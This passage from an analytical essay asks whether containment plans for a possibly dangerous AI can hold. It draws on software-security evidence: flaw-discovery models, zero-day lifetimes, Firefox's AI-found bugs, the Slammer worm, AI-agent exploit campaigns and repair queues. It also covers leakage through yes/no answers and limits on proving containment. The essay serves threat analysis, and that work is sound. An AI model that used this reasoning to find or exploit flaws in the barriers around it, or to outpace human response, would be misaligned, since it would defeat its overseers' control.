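|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Beyond five units, the defender has found so many that the attacker increasingly finds flaws it can't use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

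The model is less reassuring if the attacker needs only one zero-day. The attacker's chance of having one stays at 90 per cent or more until the defender finds the last flaw. (If chance also affects how many flaws each side finds, the figure when the defender puts in nine units of effort is about 61 per cent, which is still high.) Before then, the defender's work makes the attacker work harder. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs one unit of effort if the defender does nothing, two if the defender puts in five, and ten if the defender puts in nine.

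Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used deception to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. If both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended those sites more easily. Missile defence is probably an exception, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can fire only so many. If it fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and nine in ten interceptors hit, an attack with ten missiles lands one hit and an attack with 100 lands ten. A containment plan has a similar weakness if it relies on a filter that catches a fixed share of attempts. It is more like the border wall if its makers can list and close every way out.

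The software model assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Relaxing the second assumption helps the defender, because both sides then tend to find the same flaws. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, so searching for flaws does defenders little good. This fits the early part of the model, where there are many flaws and little effort. The assumption about new flaws matters more, because a system that keeps growing may always have an open flaw even if each one is eventually repaired, as Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*.

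Garfinkel and Dafoe applied the model to automated flaw-finding and called the short-term effect ambiguous. They thought the long-term effect would decisively favour defenders if the tools found a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many organisations invest too little to benefit. For example, only 32 per cent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. An organisation that invests too little could remain in the part of the model that favours attackers while a large technology company moved out of it.

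More recent models give different answers about what happens if AI speeds up both sides equally. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the typical number of open flaws stays the same, while AI on the attacking side alone raises it substantially. In *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) allow for attackers attracting other attackers to the same flaw, and find that an equal speed-up can leave defenders worse off. Defenders have to discover a flaw and then repair it. If either task falls behind the growth in attackers, the expected number of successful attacks is infinite, because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attacks. Both models are simplified, but together they give a reason not to assume that equal access to AI would keep the balance where it is.

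### Which plans one flaw defeats

A single flaw is most dangerous to a plan with only one real barrier between the attacker and the harm. An organisation might not realise it has such a plan, because its second barrier uses the same password as the first or relies on the same overworked person. Plans that let an attacker practise unseen are also exposed, since a long series of steps offers little protection against someone who has rehearsed it.

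A plan can survive a flaw if its layers work in different ways, the attacker still has to take several steps that somebody might notice, and the defenders shut the attacker out at the first sign of trouble. An attacker may therefore need more than one flaw to defeat a harder target. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz succeeded, but it exploited four separate zero-days in Windows. Developers testing a single AI are well placed to build a plan with these properties because they control the environment and can stop the test.

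So the sufficiency premise is true of many plans, but the strong conclusion requires it to be true of all of them, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think it is. A company that can restore its files from a backup might accept a 12 per cent chance that a twenty-step attack succeeds, but that chance would be far too high for a plan whose failure could not be reversed.

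## Can a plan be made free of flaws?

The supply premise is that defenders cannot remove every flaw from a plan. If they could, an attacker's skill at finding flaws would not matter. Software is the best place to test the premise because programmers record the flaws they find and when they fix them, while hardly anyone keeps such records for organizations like museums or ministries.

### Sparse or dense

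In 2014 Americans were debating whether their government should keep the software flaws it found for use in attacks, or report them so that the makers could fix them. Schneier argued in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) that the answer depends on how many flaws there are. If there are few, every fix makes software safer and may also deprive a rival of a flaw it was relying on. If there are many, the flaws the Americans find will mostly differ from those the Chinese find, so fixing them barely hinders the Chinese.

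Dan Geer, another security specialist, wrote in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014) that repairing one flaw out of six is a noticeable improvement, but repairing one out of six thousand "has no detectable value". Geer thought flaws were scarce enough for the US government to buy up the world's supply. The government would offer ten times any competing bid and publish whatever it bought, which would make other countries' stockpiles worthless.

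Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects web traffic, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers working independently found it within two days of each other. Repairing the flaws that are easiest to find can therefore protect a program even if many others remain. If a program has 6,000 flaws and attackers' tools can find only six, repairing those six protects it until somebody builds a better tool, such as AI.

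Geer and Schneier could both be right about different software. Errata Security's *vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) argues that flaws are sparse in a program that experts study hard, such as the Chrome browser. But the world contains an enormous amount of other code, which changes fast. If so, the chance of making a plan flawless depends heavily on how much software it relies on and how often that software changes.

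### How long flaws stay secret

The research institute RAND obtained unusually good data on secret flaws from a private research group it called BUSBY. The records covered more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, estimated that an exploit and the flaw behind it lasted 6.9 years on average after the group discovered the flaw. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Half the exploits took 22 days or less to build, so the group could typically build an exploit in a few weeks and then use it for years.

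Over a year, other people discovered and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the group's collection. Treating all 14 years as a single period raises the figure to 40 per cent.

Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris found more overlap in public records. More than one party had discovered 10.1 per cent of the 2,649 flaws they examined in four widely used products. The rate was 17.1 per cent for the Firefox browser and only 2.4 per cent for OpenSSL, the software that contained Heartbleed. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017) presents these results beside RAND's. The two sets of figures are compatible, because people who collect flaws for secret use probably look in different places, and with different methods, from people who report what they find.

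The overlap could be low because flaws are dense or because each one is very hard to find, even if there are few. To illustrate the first case, suppose all the flaws in a program were equally easy to find, and public researchers found 100 of them in a year. If those 100 included 5.7 per cent of a secret collection, they would presumably be about 5.7 per cent of all the flaws, and the program would have about 1,750. (Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.) Ablon and Bogart concluded that their figures fit either explanation, or both.

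AI could increase the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find, because people who run the same model on the same program will tend to find the same flaws. That helps a defender who searches first, but less if the attacker has a better model.

Some flaws will never be repaired. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if it is in software that the maker no longer maintains. An organisation that relies on such software has no updates to install, so it has to replace the software or isolate it. Programmers remove other flaws by accident when they rewrite the surrounding code.

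### What happened to Firefox

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* points out that Firefox had been under public scrutiny for more than two decades. Anthropic's researchers chose it for that reason, as a demanding test of whether AI could find flaws that people had missed. Their model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws, 14 of them severe, and roughly 90 other bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, repaired the 22 flaws in version 148. It then searched the browser with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and in April 2026 released Firefox 150 with repairs for another 271 flaws.

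Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. It describes how software makers had quietly accepted that they would never eliminate exploits, and had tried instead to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Attackers had the advantage because an expert could spend months looking for a single flaw that the defenders' automatic tools would miss. If AI can cheaply find everything such an expert can, defenders can find those flaws too.

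Mozilla supported this by observing that the model could find every category of flaw that people find, and that it had found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found. The second observation is meant to suggest that there are no deeper flaws that only a cleverer AI could find. It is weak evidence, though, because flaws that neither people nor the model could find would not appear in the model's results. Mozilla's better argument is that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether each one worked, which limits how obscure its flaws can be.

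The jump from 22 flaws to 271 does not show that few remain either. Mozilla used a more capable model for the second search, which could find flaws the first had missed. Evidence that few remain would have to come from equally good searches that found fewer and fewer flaws.

Two weeks later, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported that 180 of the 271 flaws were of high severity, meaning that something as ordinary as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 required unusual behaviour by the victim, and 11 were little more than annoyances. Some of the flaws it described were 15 or 20 years old. The total doesn't show how many ways there were into somebody's computer, because Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out whether a flaw is usable, and an attacker usually needs several flaws together to get through the browser's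 layers of protection.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month throughout 2025. In April 2026 it fixed 423, including those it found by other means, and more than 100 people contributed code. It acknowledged that it had not yet found all the bugs.

Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favoured defenders, provided they could write patches and get them to users quickly. Speed matters because attackers can use a published patch to work out what to exploit before users receive it, as Ament, Edelman and Barry found with Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026).

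Later Firefox releases have not shown that the flaws are running out. In Firefox 151, Mozilla (2026) repaired serious memory errors that had been present in Firefox 150, the release with the 271 repairs. Mozilla (2026) repaired more in Firefox 152 and presumed that an attacker could have exploited some of them with enough effort. In October, TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) reported 167 security repairs in Firefox 159. TecStudio attributed all 167 discoveries to OpenAI's tools in its headline, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI claimed only 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws for its model GPT-6 Cyber.

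These numbers are hard to compare with April's. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla used to group many internally discovered flaws under one public entry but now publishes an entry for each. Firefox also switched to a faster release cycle in September. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that counts of public entries are not a reliable measure of security.

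The effort spent on repairs may be a better guide. By November the Firefox team was spending 27 per cent of its engineering effort on security flaws, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Google's Chrome team repaired a record 429 flaws in June. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, thinks AI is advancing fast enough for engineers to repair weaknesses before criminals use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the many flaws AI is discovering could cause more outages if companies handle them badly.

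The number of flaws can also stay finite without ever reaching zero. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws to a program each month while testers remove a tenth of those present. The total settles at about 200, where additions and removals balance. If the testers remove half each month, it settles at 40. Catching flaws before release can work even better. If only two of the 20 new flaws get through each month, the total settles at about 20, even if testers remove only a tenth. Mozilla intended to do this by having AI check each change as programmers submitted it.

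Mozilla said in a footnote that its optimism depends on people still being able to understand the software. As AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to follow, and the difficulty of finding flaws may grow at least as fast as the search improves. Geer had a similar worry in 2014, when colleagues were seeing web applications of more than two gigabytes, with 20,000 variables, that only machines could have written. Geer could not say which side of the argument this supported. Machine-written code is still the biggest reason to doubt Mozilla's prediction, since the technology that finds flaws can also introduce new ones.

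### Repairing whole families

Programmers can sometimes fix several flaws with one change. Researchers had reported several attacks of the same type that got through one of Firefox's inner barriers. Instead of fixing each one separately, Mozilla changed the design so that this type of attack stopped working. AI models later searched for ways through the barrier, and the records contain many attempts of this type, which the new design blocked.

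Majumdar and Chavan calculate how much time such repairs can save. Suppose a system is open to N attacks, and in each round a tester tries one of the N at random. If the attack works, the defenders repair the flaw before the next round. When k attacks still work, the chance of trying one of them is k/N, so the next discovery takes N/k rounds on average. Adding up these waits, from k = N down to k = 1, gives an average total of

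N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

The sum in brackets is the harmonic number H_N. For 100 attacks it is about 5.19, so clearing them all takes about 519 rounds. The first 50 repairs take only about 69 rounds, while the last ten take about 293, including 100 for the final one. Later repairs take longer because the tester keeps trying attacks that no longer work.

Suppose the attacks belong to m families of equal size, and discovering any attack leads to a repair that stops its whole family. The same reasoning then applies to families rather than single attacks, so the average falls to m × H_m.

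| Number of families | Attacks in each | Average rounds to clear all 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 519 |
| 50 | 2 | 225 |
| 20 | 5 | 72 |
| 10 | 10 | 29 |
| 5 | 20 | 11 |

Schneier made the same point without the mathematics in 2014, saying that tools for removing whole classes of flaws greatly improve security. One way to remove them is to replace old code with code in a safer programming language. Mozilla has replaced some of its old code with Rust, a language that prevents certain common errors, but says it cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code.

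The saving is smaller if one family is hard to find. If only one test in 100 tries an attack from a particular family, finding that family will take 100 rounds on average, however quickly the others are found. The 20-year-old flaws in Firefox presumably survived for a similar reason.

The calculation also assumes that testers have some chance of finding every remaining attack, that every repair works, and that later changes don't undo earlier repairs. Failed repairs that do no damage only slow the work. If half of all repairs fail, clearing 100 separate attacks takes about 1,037 rounds instead of 519. An attack that the testers' methods can never find is more serious, because the work never finishes and the test results won't show that. If the system keeps growing, there may always be an attack that still works.

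Even when all the conditions hold, the defenders can't easily tell when they have finished. Suppose one of the 100 attacks still works. The chance of missing it in 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so 100 rounds without a discovery are weak evidence that no working attack remains. It takes 459 rounds to bring that chance below 1 per cent.

The people designing a containment plan have an advantage over Mozilla because they can often choose an arrangement with few families of attack from the start. If they let an AI use the internet and block dangerous websites, they need another repair for every site they missed. Removing the network connection blocks every site at once, but it also prevents any useful work that requires the internet.

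### What a proof guarantees

Testing covers only the cases that somebody tries. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers can receive about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different pairs, far too many to check one by one, but a mathematical proof can establish that it gives the right answer for every pair. In a comment on Schneier's post about Firefox, one reader argued that programmers should design a program to work, prove that it works, and check the proof, rather than write faulty software and then hunt for all the bugs.

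In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed building powerful AIs that provably meet requirements set by people, and argued that no other path could guarantee safety. Proofs about large programs take a great deal of work, but they expected advanced AI to do much of it. People would not have to trust the AI that found a proof, because checking one is a mechanical task that a much simpler program can do.

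A proof about a program relies on descriptions of the program and the machine it runs on, and on an exact statement of what the program must or must not do. If any of these doesn't match reality, even a valid proof doesn't protect anybody.

A proof about a machine can fail in practice because descriptions of machines leave things out. For example, a proof that a program never changes a certain area of memory might assume that each memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. Researchers have shown that in some memory chips, activity in one row of cells can disturb the cells next to it, so that a program alters data it has no permission to touch. Other researchers recovered a device's secret key from a video of a power light, which flickered very slightly as the processor worked. Even a flawless proof that the device's software never reveals the key would not have covered this leak,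 because the power light is not part of the software.

Stating the requirement can be just as hard. One old proposal for containing a very intelligent AI is to let it answer only yes or no. A proof could plausibly guarantee that nothing else leaves the computer, because "one of two signals" is easy to define exactly. But people ask the questions in order to act on the answers, and nobody has an exact definition of an answer that is safe to act on. The restriction also limits information less than it seems to. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and twenty can distinguish more than a million.

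Majumdar and Chavan checked several of their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. This makes it nearly certain that repeated testing and repair will eventually secure a system of fixed size if their conditions hold. But Lean cannot establish that a particular company's testers can find every attack or that its repairs work, so someone has to check these directly.

A program that has been proved correct can therefore still fail if one of the proof's assumptions is false. Proof is often worthwhile anyway, because a short list of assumptions is easier to inspect than a million lines of code, and an attacker of ordinary ability may be unable to break any of them. It is less reassuring against an attacker who specialises in finding what everyone else has taken for granted.

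### The theorem about harmful programs

A stronger objection would be that mathematics rules out a secure plan. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can work out. They prove that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people.

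Their proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would run for ever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and vice versa, so the prediction would be wrong in either case.

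Alfonseca and colleagues show that there can be no perfect test for whether a program will do harm. For any program and input, one can build a larger program that first runs the original on that input, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The larger program reaches the harmful part only if the original stops. Anyone with a perfect test for harm could therefore use it to find out whether any given program stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

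The theorem is sound, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. A plan that also blocks some harmless programs does not meet this definition, but it might still be safe. For example, a checker could allow only programs it has proved harmless. It would block many useful programs, but the theorem does not rule out such a checker.

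The theorem also does not prevent anyone from settling the question for one particular program. The paper notes that Turing's result does not make every program unpredictable. It means only that any given method will fail on some programs. For example, a program that a timer cuts off after a billion steps will certainly stop. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer that runs without outside input must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so somebody could in principle work out the answer, although for most computers this would take absurdly long.

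Another of the paper's examples is that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program accepts exactly one input, as a simple password checker should. Programmers can still write a password checker and prove that it works, because they choose the program.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that people can verify restricted types of program, such as those used for train scheduling, but they don't think this helps with superintelligence. People would want such an AI for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it would have to be able to run any program and take in information about the whole state of the world. Containment would then always involve some chance of error, however small.

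This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prove that the AI itself is harmless, which Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal would require in some form. It matters less for a plan designed for an AI that may be dangerous and built around a barrier to contain it, because the barrier can be a small program that does one simple thing, and its makers can refuse to add features. The theorem therefore does not establish the strong version of the supply premise, that no amount of preparation can leave a plan without a usable flaw.

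The experience with Firefox is better evidence for a more modest version. Its defenders had money, experts and some of the best AI models available, but they were still finding serious flaws seven months after announcing that the flaws were finite. They also kept changing the product throughout that time. Anyone whose plan depends on software of that size should assume the software has a flaw. A plan built around a small, fixed barrier has a much better chance of having flawless software, but somebody still has to decide what may pass through the barrier and when to switch it off.

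## The race between attack and repair

The speed premise is that the AI uses a flaw before people respond. This depends partly on how quickly people decide and partly on a race between attack and repair. The race is easier to measure because computers record the time of almost every event.

An attacker has to find a flaw, turn it into a working exploit and then get into one system after another, and may be quick at one of these steps but slow at the others. In 2024, for example, security researchers found several flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, but could see no way to exploit them, so the flaws stayed in place, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. In 2026, about two years after the discovery, another team, Calif, built working exploits with some help from AI. PHP's maintainers released repairs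 on 21 October, and much of the industry braced for mass break-ins that mostly didn't happen.

### What an hour is worth

Response time matters most when an attack spreads from victim to victim, because the number of victims can grow exponentially. Suppose an attack starts in one system and the number of victims doubles every hour. After six hours it has reached 64 systems (2⁶), and after a day it could have reached nearly 16.8 million (2²⁴). Responding after a day instead of six hours takes four times as long but could leave about 262,000 times as many victims.

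The number of exposed systems limits the damage. If only 75,000 have the flaw, the attack reaches all of them in a little more than 16 hours. Cutting the response time from 24 hours to 17 then saves none of them, while cutting it from ten hours to nine halves the damage. Defenders who are far too slow therefore gain nothing from small improvements, and may do better to reduce the number of exposed systems beforehand.

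### A worm with no intelligence

Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer), began to spread shortly before 05.30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Their fuller account, *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), reports that the worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached over 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes. At the doubling rate, this would have taken a little over two minutes, but the worm slowed down because it clogged the networks it was travelling through and kept trying machines it had already infected.

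The Slammer worm was crude and only 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. Its author had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit and made mistakes in the part that chose targets. A researcher had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch months before the attack.

Slammer also contained no instructions to do harm, but its traffic overloaded networks and crashed equipment. It interfered with elections, caused airlines to cancel flights, and disabled part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. According to *Slammer Worm Dissection*, a worm designed to do damage would probably have had far more severe effects.

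People responded quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. If it had used a busier channel, blocking might have done more harm than the worm did. The blocking relieved the networks but didn't limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones. A stealthier worm could have stopped sending traffic after ten minutes, and people would probably have taken hours or days to identify the attack. The researchers concluded that only automatic defences could work against anything this fast.

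Earlier patching would have left fewer machines to infect and slowed the worm's spread. A worm that picks addresses at random finds victims less often when fewer machines are exposed, so halving the number of exposed machines makes each doubling of infections take twice as long. The table applies this to Slammer, ignoring congestion and repeated infections.

| Further share of machines patched beforehand | Machines still exposed | Doubling time | Time to reach them all |
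|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 7,500 | 85 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 750 | 14 minutes | 2¼ hours |

If nine in ten of the machines it infected had been patched, the Slammer worm would have done far less damage, but it might still have finished spreading before most sites began blocking it. People would have had time to intervene only if around 99 per cent had been patched.

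The speed premise was therefore true of some attacks two decades ago, without AI. But Slammer relied on a flaw that someone else had found and an exploit that someone else had published, and it could only use the machines it reached to send out more copies of itself. An AI attacker might be able to find the flaw and write the exploit itself.

### Four hours and 26 seconds

The best-documented example from 2026 involves PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage their printers. Its maker published a warning about security flaws on 27 August, and a repaired version was available by 31 August, when an attacker started work. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, reconstructed what followed almost to the second.

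The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, began at 14.45 UTC with an empty workspace. AI agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek developed and tested exploits. At 18.39, just under four hours later, the attacker broke into a real target, an organisation in Australia, and by 21.00 had full control of its network. The main campaign began at 08.30 the next morning, with hundreds of agents. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, as well as systems belonging to victims GreyNoise could not identify.

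The exploit took hours to build, whereas the research group in RAND's study typically needed about three weeks. This gap somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because the attacker in the PaperCut case could compare the old software with the repaired version to see what had changed. Still, four days after the warning, an attacker could break in within seconds at any organisation that had not installed the repair.

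The later figures are less alarming. At the pace of the first 26 seconds, the agents would have got through all 440 systems in about 17 minutes, but they took 31 hours. They were working through a list of targets, so new victims did not help them find more, and the break-ins slowed down instead of doubling as a worm's would have. A firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped them on one target.

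The agents took passwords from 280 of the 440 systems, but GreyNoise saw them gain full control at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent of those it identified. Each takeover took between 5 and 144 minutes. The 3 per cent may understate what the agents could have done, because the attacker left many victims alone for days after the first break-in. Some of the other organisations may also have had better internal defences, since GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still matters against attackers with AI.

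On Amazon's security blog, Moses describes another campaign, in which a Russian-speaking attacker used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. People were behind both this campaign and the PaperCut one, and both are consistent with the NCSC's view that AI has mainly made familiar attacks faster.

### Attacks that begin before the repair

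Defenders have long relied on a period of secrecy, called an embargo, for a head start. In the usual sequence, as *Reputation Radar #17* (Reput.io, 2026) describes it, someone finds a flaw, the maker repairs it quietly, everyone publishes on the same day, and the race begins.

Defenders now have little time to repair a flaw after it is published. When the makers of React, a widely used tool for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw on 3 December 2025, Amazon saw attempts to exploit it within hours. In the case of PHP, Moses reports that one of Amazon's decoy systems recorded an attempt on 17 October 2026, four days before the embargo ended. The attacker might have learned of the flaws through a leak or found them independently.

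Defenders also acted early. The security company CrowdSec released a temporary filter 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official repair. The filter blocks suspicious requests before they reach the flawed software, and it stopped its first attack 24 minutes after its release, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). Such a filter can reduce the time websites are exposed without waiting for the software's maker, but it protects only the websites that use it, and only against attacks it recognises.

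Many attacks followed, but most failed. By the morning of 26 October, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on a decoy set up to make them easy. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. The first serious damage came to light two days later. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers with links to China had compromised 24 firewalls after using the PHP flaws against targets in four countries, and had reached a network linked to the US government.

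The attackers struggled to turn knowledge of the flaws into a reliable exploit. CrowdSec found that no public exploit yet worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. The security firm Trail of Bits said it had built one that did, but kept it private. Defenders had extra time partly because people who could build a reliable exploit chose not to publish it, and defenders can't count on that every time.

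Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had a more worrying experience with a much smaller project. He posted a repair for other programmers to discuss. Discussion normally takes a few days, and the repair is released to users within a week or two. About ten minutes after he posted it, his website was receiving probes for that type of flaw, according to Willison (2026). The usual release schedule is 1,000 to 2,000 times as long as those ten minutes.

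Madhavapeddy then gave AI agents only a rough idea of the flaw. One model, Claude Fable, refused the task. Another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, found the flaw and produced an exploit in under a minute, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch existed, and that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" now seems to be enough.

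This is one flaw in one project, and the early probes were attempts rather than break-ins. An agent that has heard a rumour also has a much easier job than one searching a large program without knowing where to look or whether a flaw exists. But people who repair software in the open have to discuss what they are repairing. If a hint is enough for an agent to find the flaw, users are effectively exposed from the start of that discussion, though they cannot install the fix until it is released.

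A few very early attacks can make the average time to exploitation negative, even when prompt patching would stop most attacks. A reader commenting on Schneier's post cites M-Trends, an annual report on break-ins, for an average of minus seven days, meaning a week before the patch is released. Attackers would produce that average if they exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it. Anyone who installed patches within two days would still have been safe from nine of the ten.

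Most organisations are not that quick. Most British businesses have no policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Even a business that always did so could still have had ten days left to install PaperCut's patch when the attacker started work. Faster patching would therefore prevent many attacks, but it can't stop attackers from using a flaw before a patch exists.

### When repairs have to queue

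AI also makes more work for the people who repair flaws. The file-copying program rclone received about 20 reports of security flaws in its first ten years. In August 2026 its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, told other programmers that more than 40 had arrived in the past month, about 240 times the old rate. Roughly three-quarters of these contained something worth looking at. Willison also quotes Craig-Wood as saying that official catalogue numbers for flaws were taking three to four weeks to arrive, up from two or three days.

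Queueing theory explains why delays can grow much faster than the workload. In the model by Cosandal and colleagues, new flaws appear at an average rate γ, and defenders can repair them at a rate μ. The average time from discovering a flaw to repairing it is 1/(μ − γ). For a team that can repair 10 flaws a week, this average is half a week if 8 flaws arrive each week, two weeks if 9.5 arrive, and ten weeks if 9.9 arrive. If more than 10 arrive each week, the backlog grows without limit.

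The model then adds attackers. Once attackers know about a flaw, each of them draws in others at a rate λ (lambda), and each uses the flaw and leaves at a rate θ (theta). The number of attackers therefore tends to grow at a rate of λ − θ. The defenders must discover the flaw, at a rate δ (delta), before they can put it in the queue. The average number of successful attacks per flaw is finite only if

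λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ.

The average stays finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws, and also more slowly than repairs clear the queue. Suppose the chance that a flaw is still open halves every month, while the number of attackers using it doubles. Each month then adds as much to the average as the month before, so the average grows without limit.

In the researchers' example, AI doubles both sides' abilities, but new flaws still appear at a rate of 0.8 and attackers still leave at a rate of 0.25.

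| | Before AI | AI doubles both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which attackers multiply | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Rate at which defenders discover flaws | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Rate at which repairs clear the queue | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average successful attacks per flaw | 34 | No limit |

The doubling is fair, but its effects are uneven. Repair capacity rises from 1 to 2 while new flaws still use only 0.8, so spare capacity grows sixfold. Attackers draw in newcomers twice as fast but leave no sooner, so their growth rate nearly quadruples and they overtake discovery, which only doubles.

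Speeding up discovery or repair doesn't help if the other is the bottleneck. Suppose that, in the situation before AI, attackers began to multiply at a rate of 0.22, slightly above the 0.20 at which repairs clear the queue. Discovering flaws ten times as fast would still leave the average without a limit, because the flaws would wait too long for repair. Raising repair capacity by a tenth would be enough, since repairs would then clear the queue at 0.30. Cosandal and colleagues prove that when discovery and repair share a fixed budget, the best division makes the two rates in the condition equal. For a project in rclone's position, with plenty of good reports and one tired maintainer, this suggests spending on repair.

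The researchers chose these numbers as an illustration, and the average is infinite only if attackers keep recruiting more attackers for as long as a flaw stays open. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite. The first days of the PHP attacks look more like that version. CrowdSec counted about 130 new sources of attack a day from Friday to Sunday, with no sign of growth. The warning about bottlenecks is more robust than the infinite average, because it holds whenever defenders must finish one job before starting another.

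### Where fast thinking has to wait

Even if AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed, as Amodei expects, an attack would not speed up by as much, because part of any attack is spent waiting for a file to download, a server to reply, or an employee to come to work and log on.

Let s be the share of a task that a person would spend waiting on the outside world, and suppose that an AI does the rest k times faster. If the whole task takes a person one unit of time, the AI needs s for the waiting and (1 − s)/k for the thinking. The whole task therefore speeds up by a factor of

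1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

In computing, Amdahl's law says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a job takes a person 100 hours, 20 of them spent waiting, an AI that thinks 50 times faster does the 80 hours of work in 1.6 hours but still waits for 20. It finishes in 21.6 hours, which is about 4.6 times as fast as the person.

| Speed of thought | 5% waiting | 20% waiting | 50% waiting |
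|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 times human | 14.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 times human | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Once an AI thinks fast, thinking even faster saves little time on a task that also involves waiting. If a person would spend half of the task waiting, an AI at the low end of Amodei's range of speeds would finish almost as soon as one that thinks infinitely fast.

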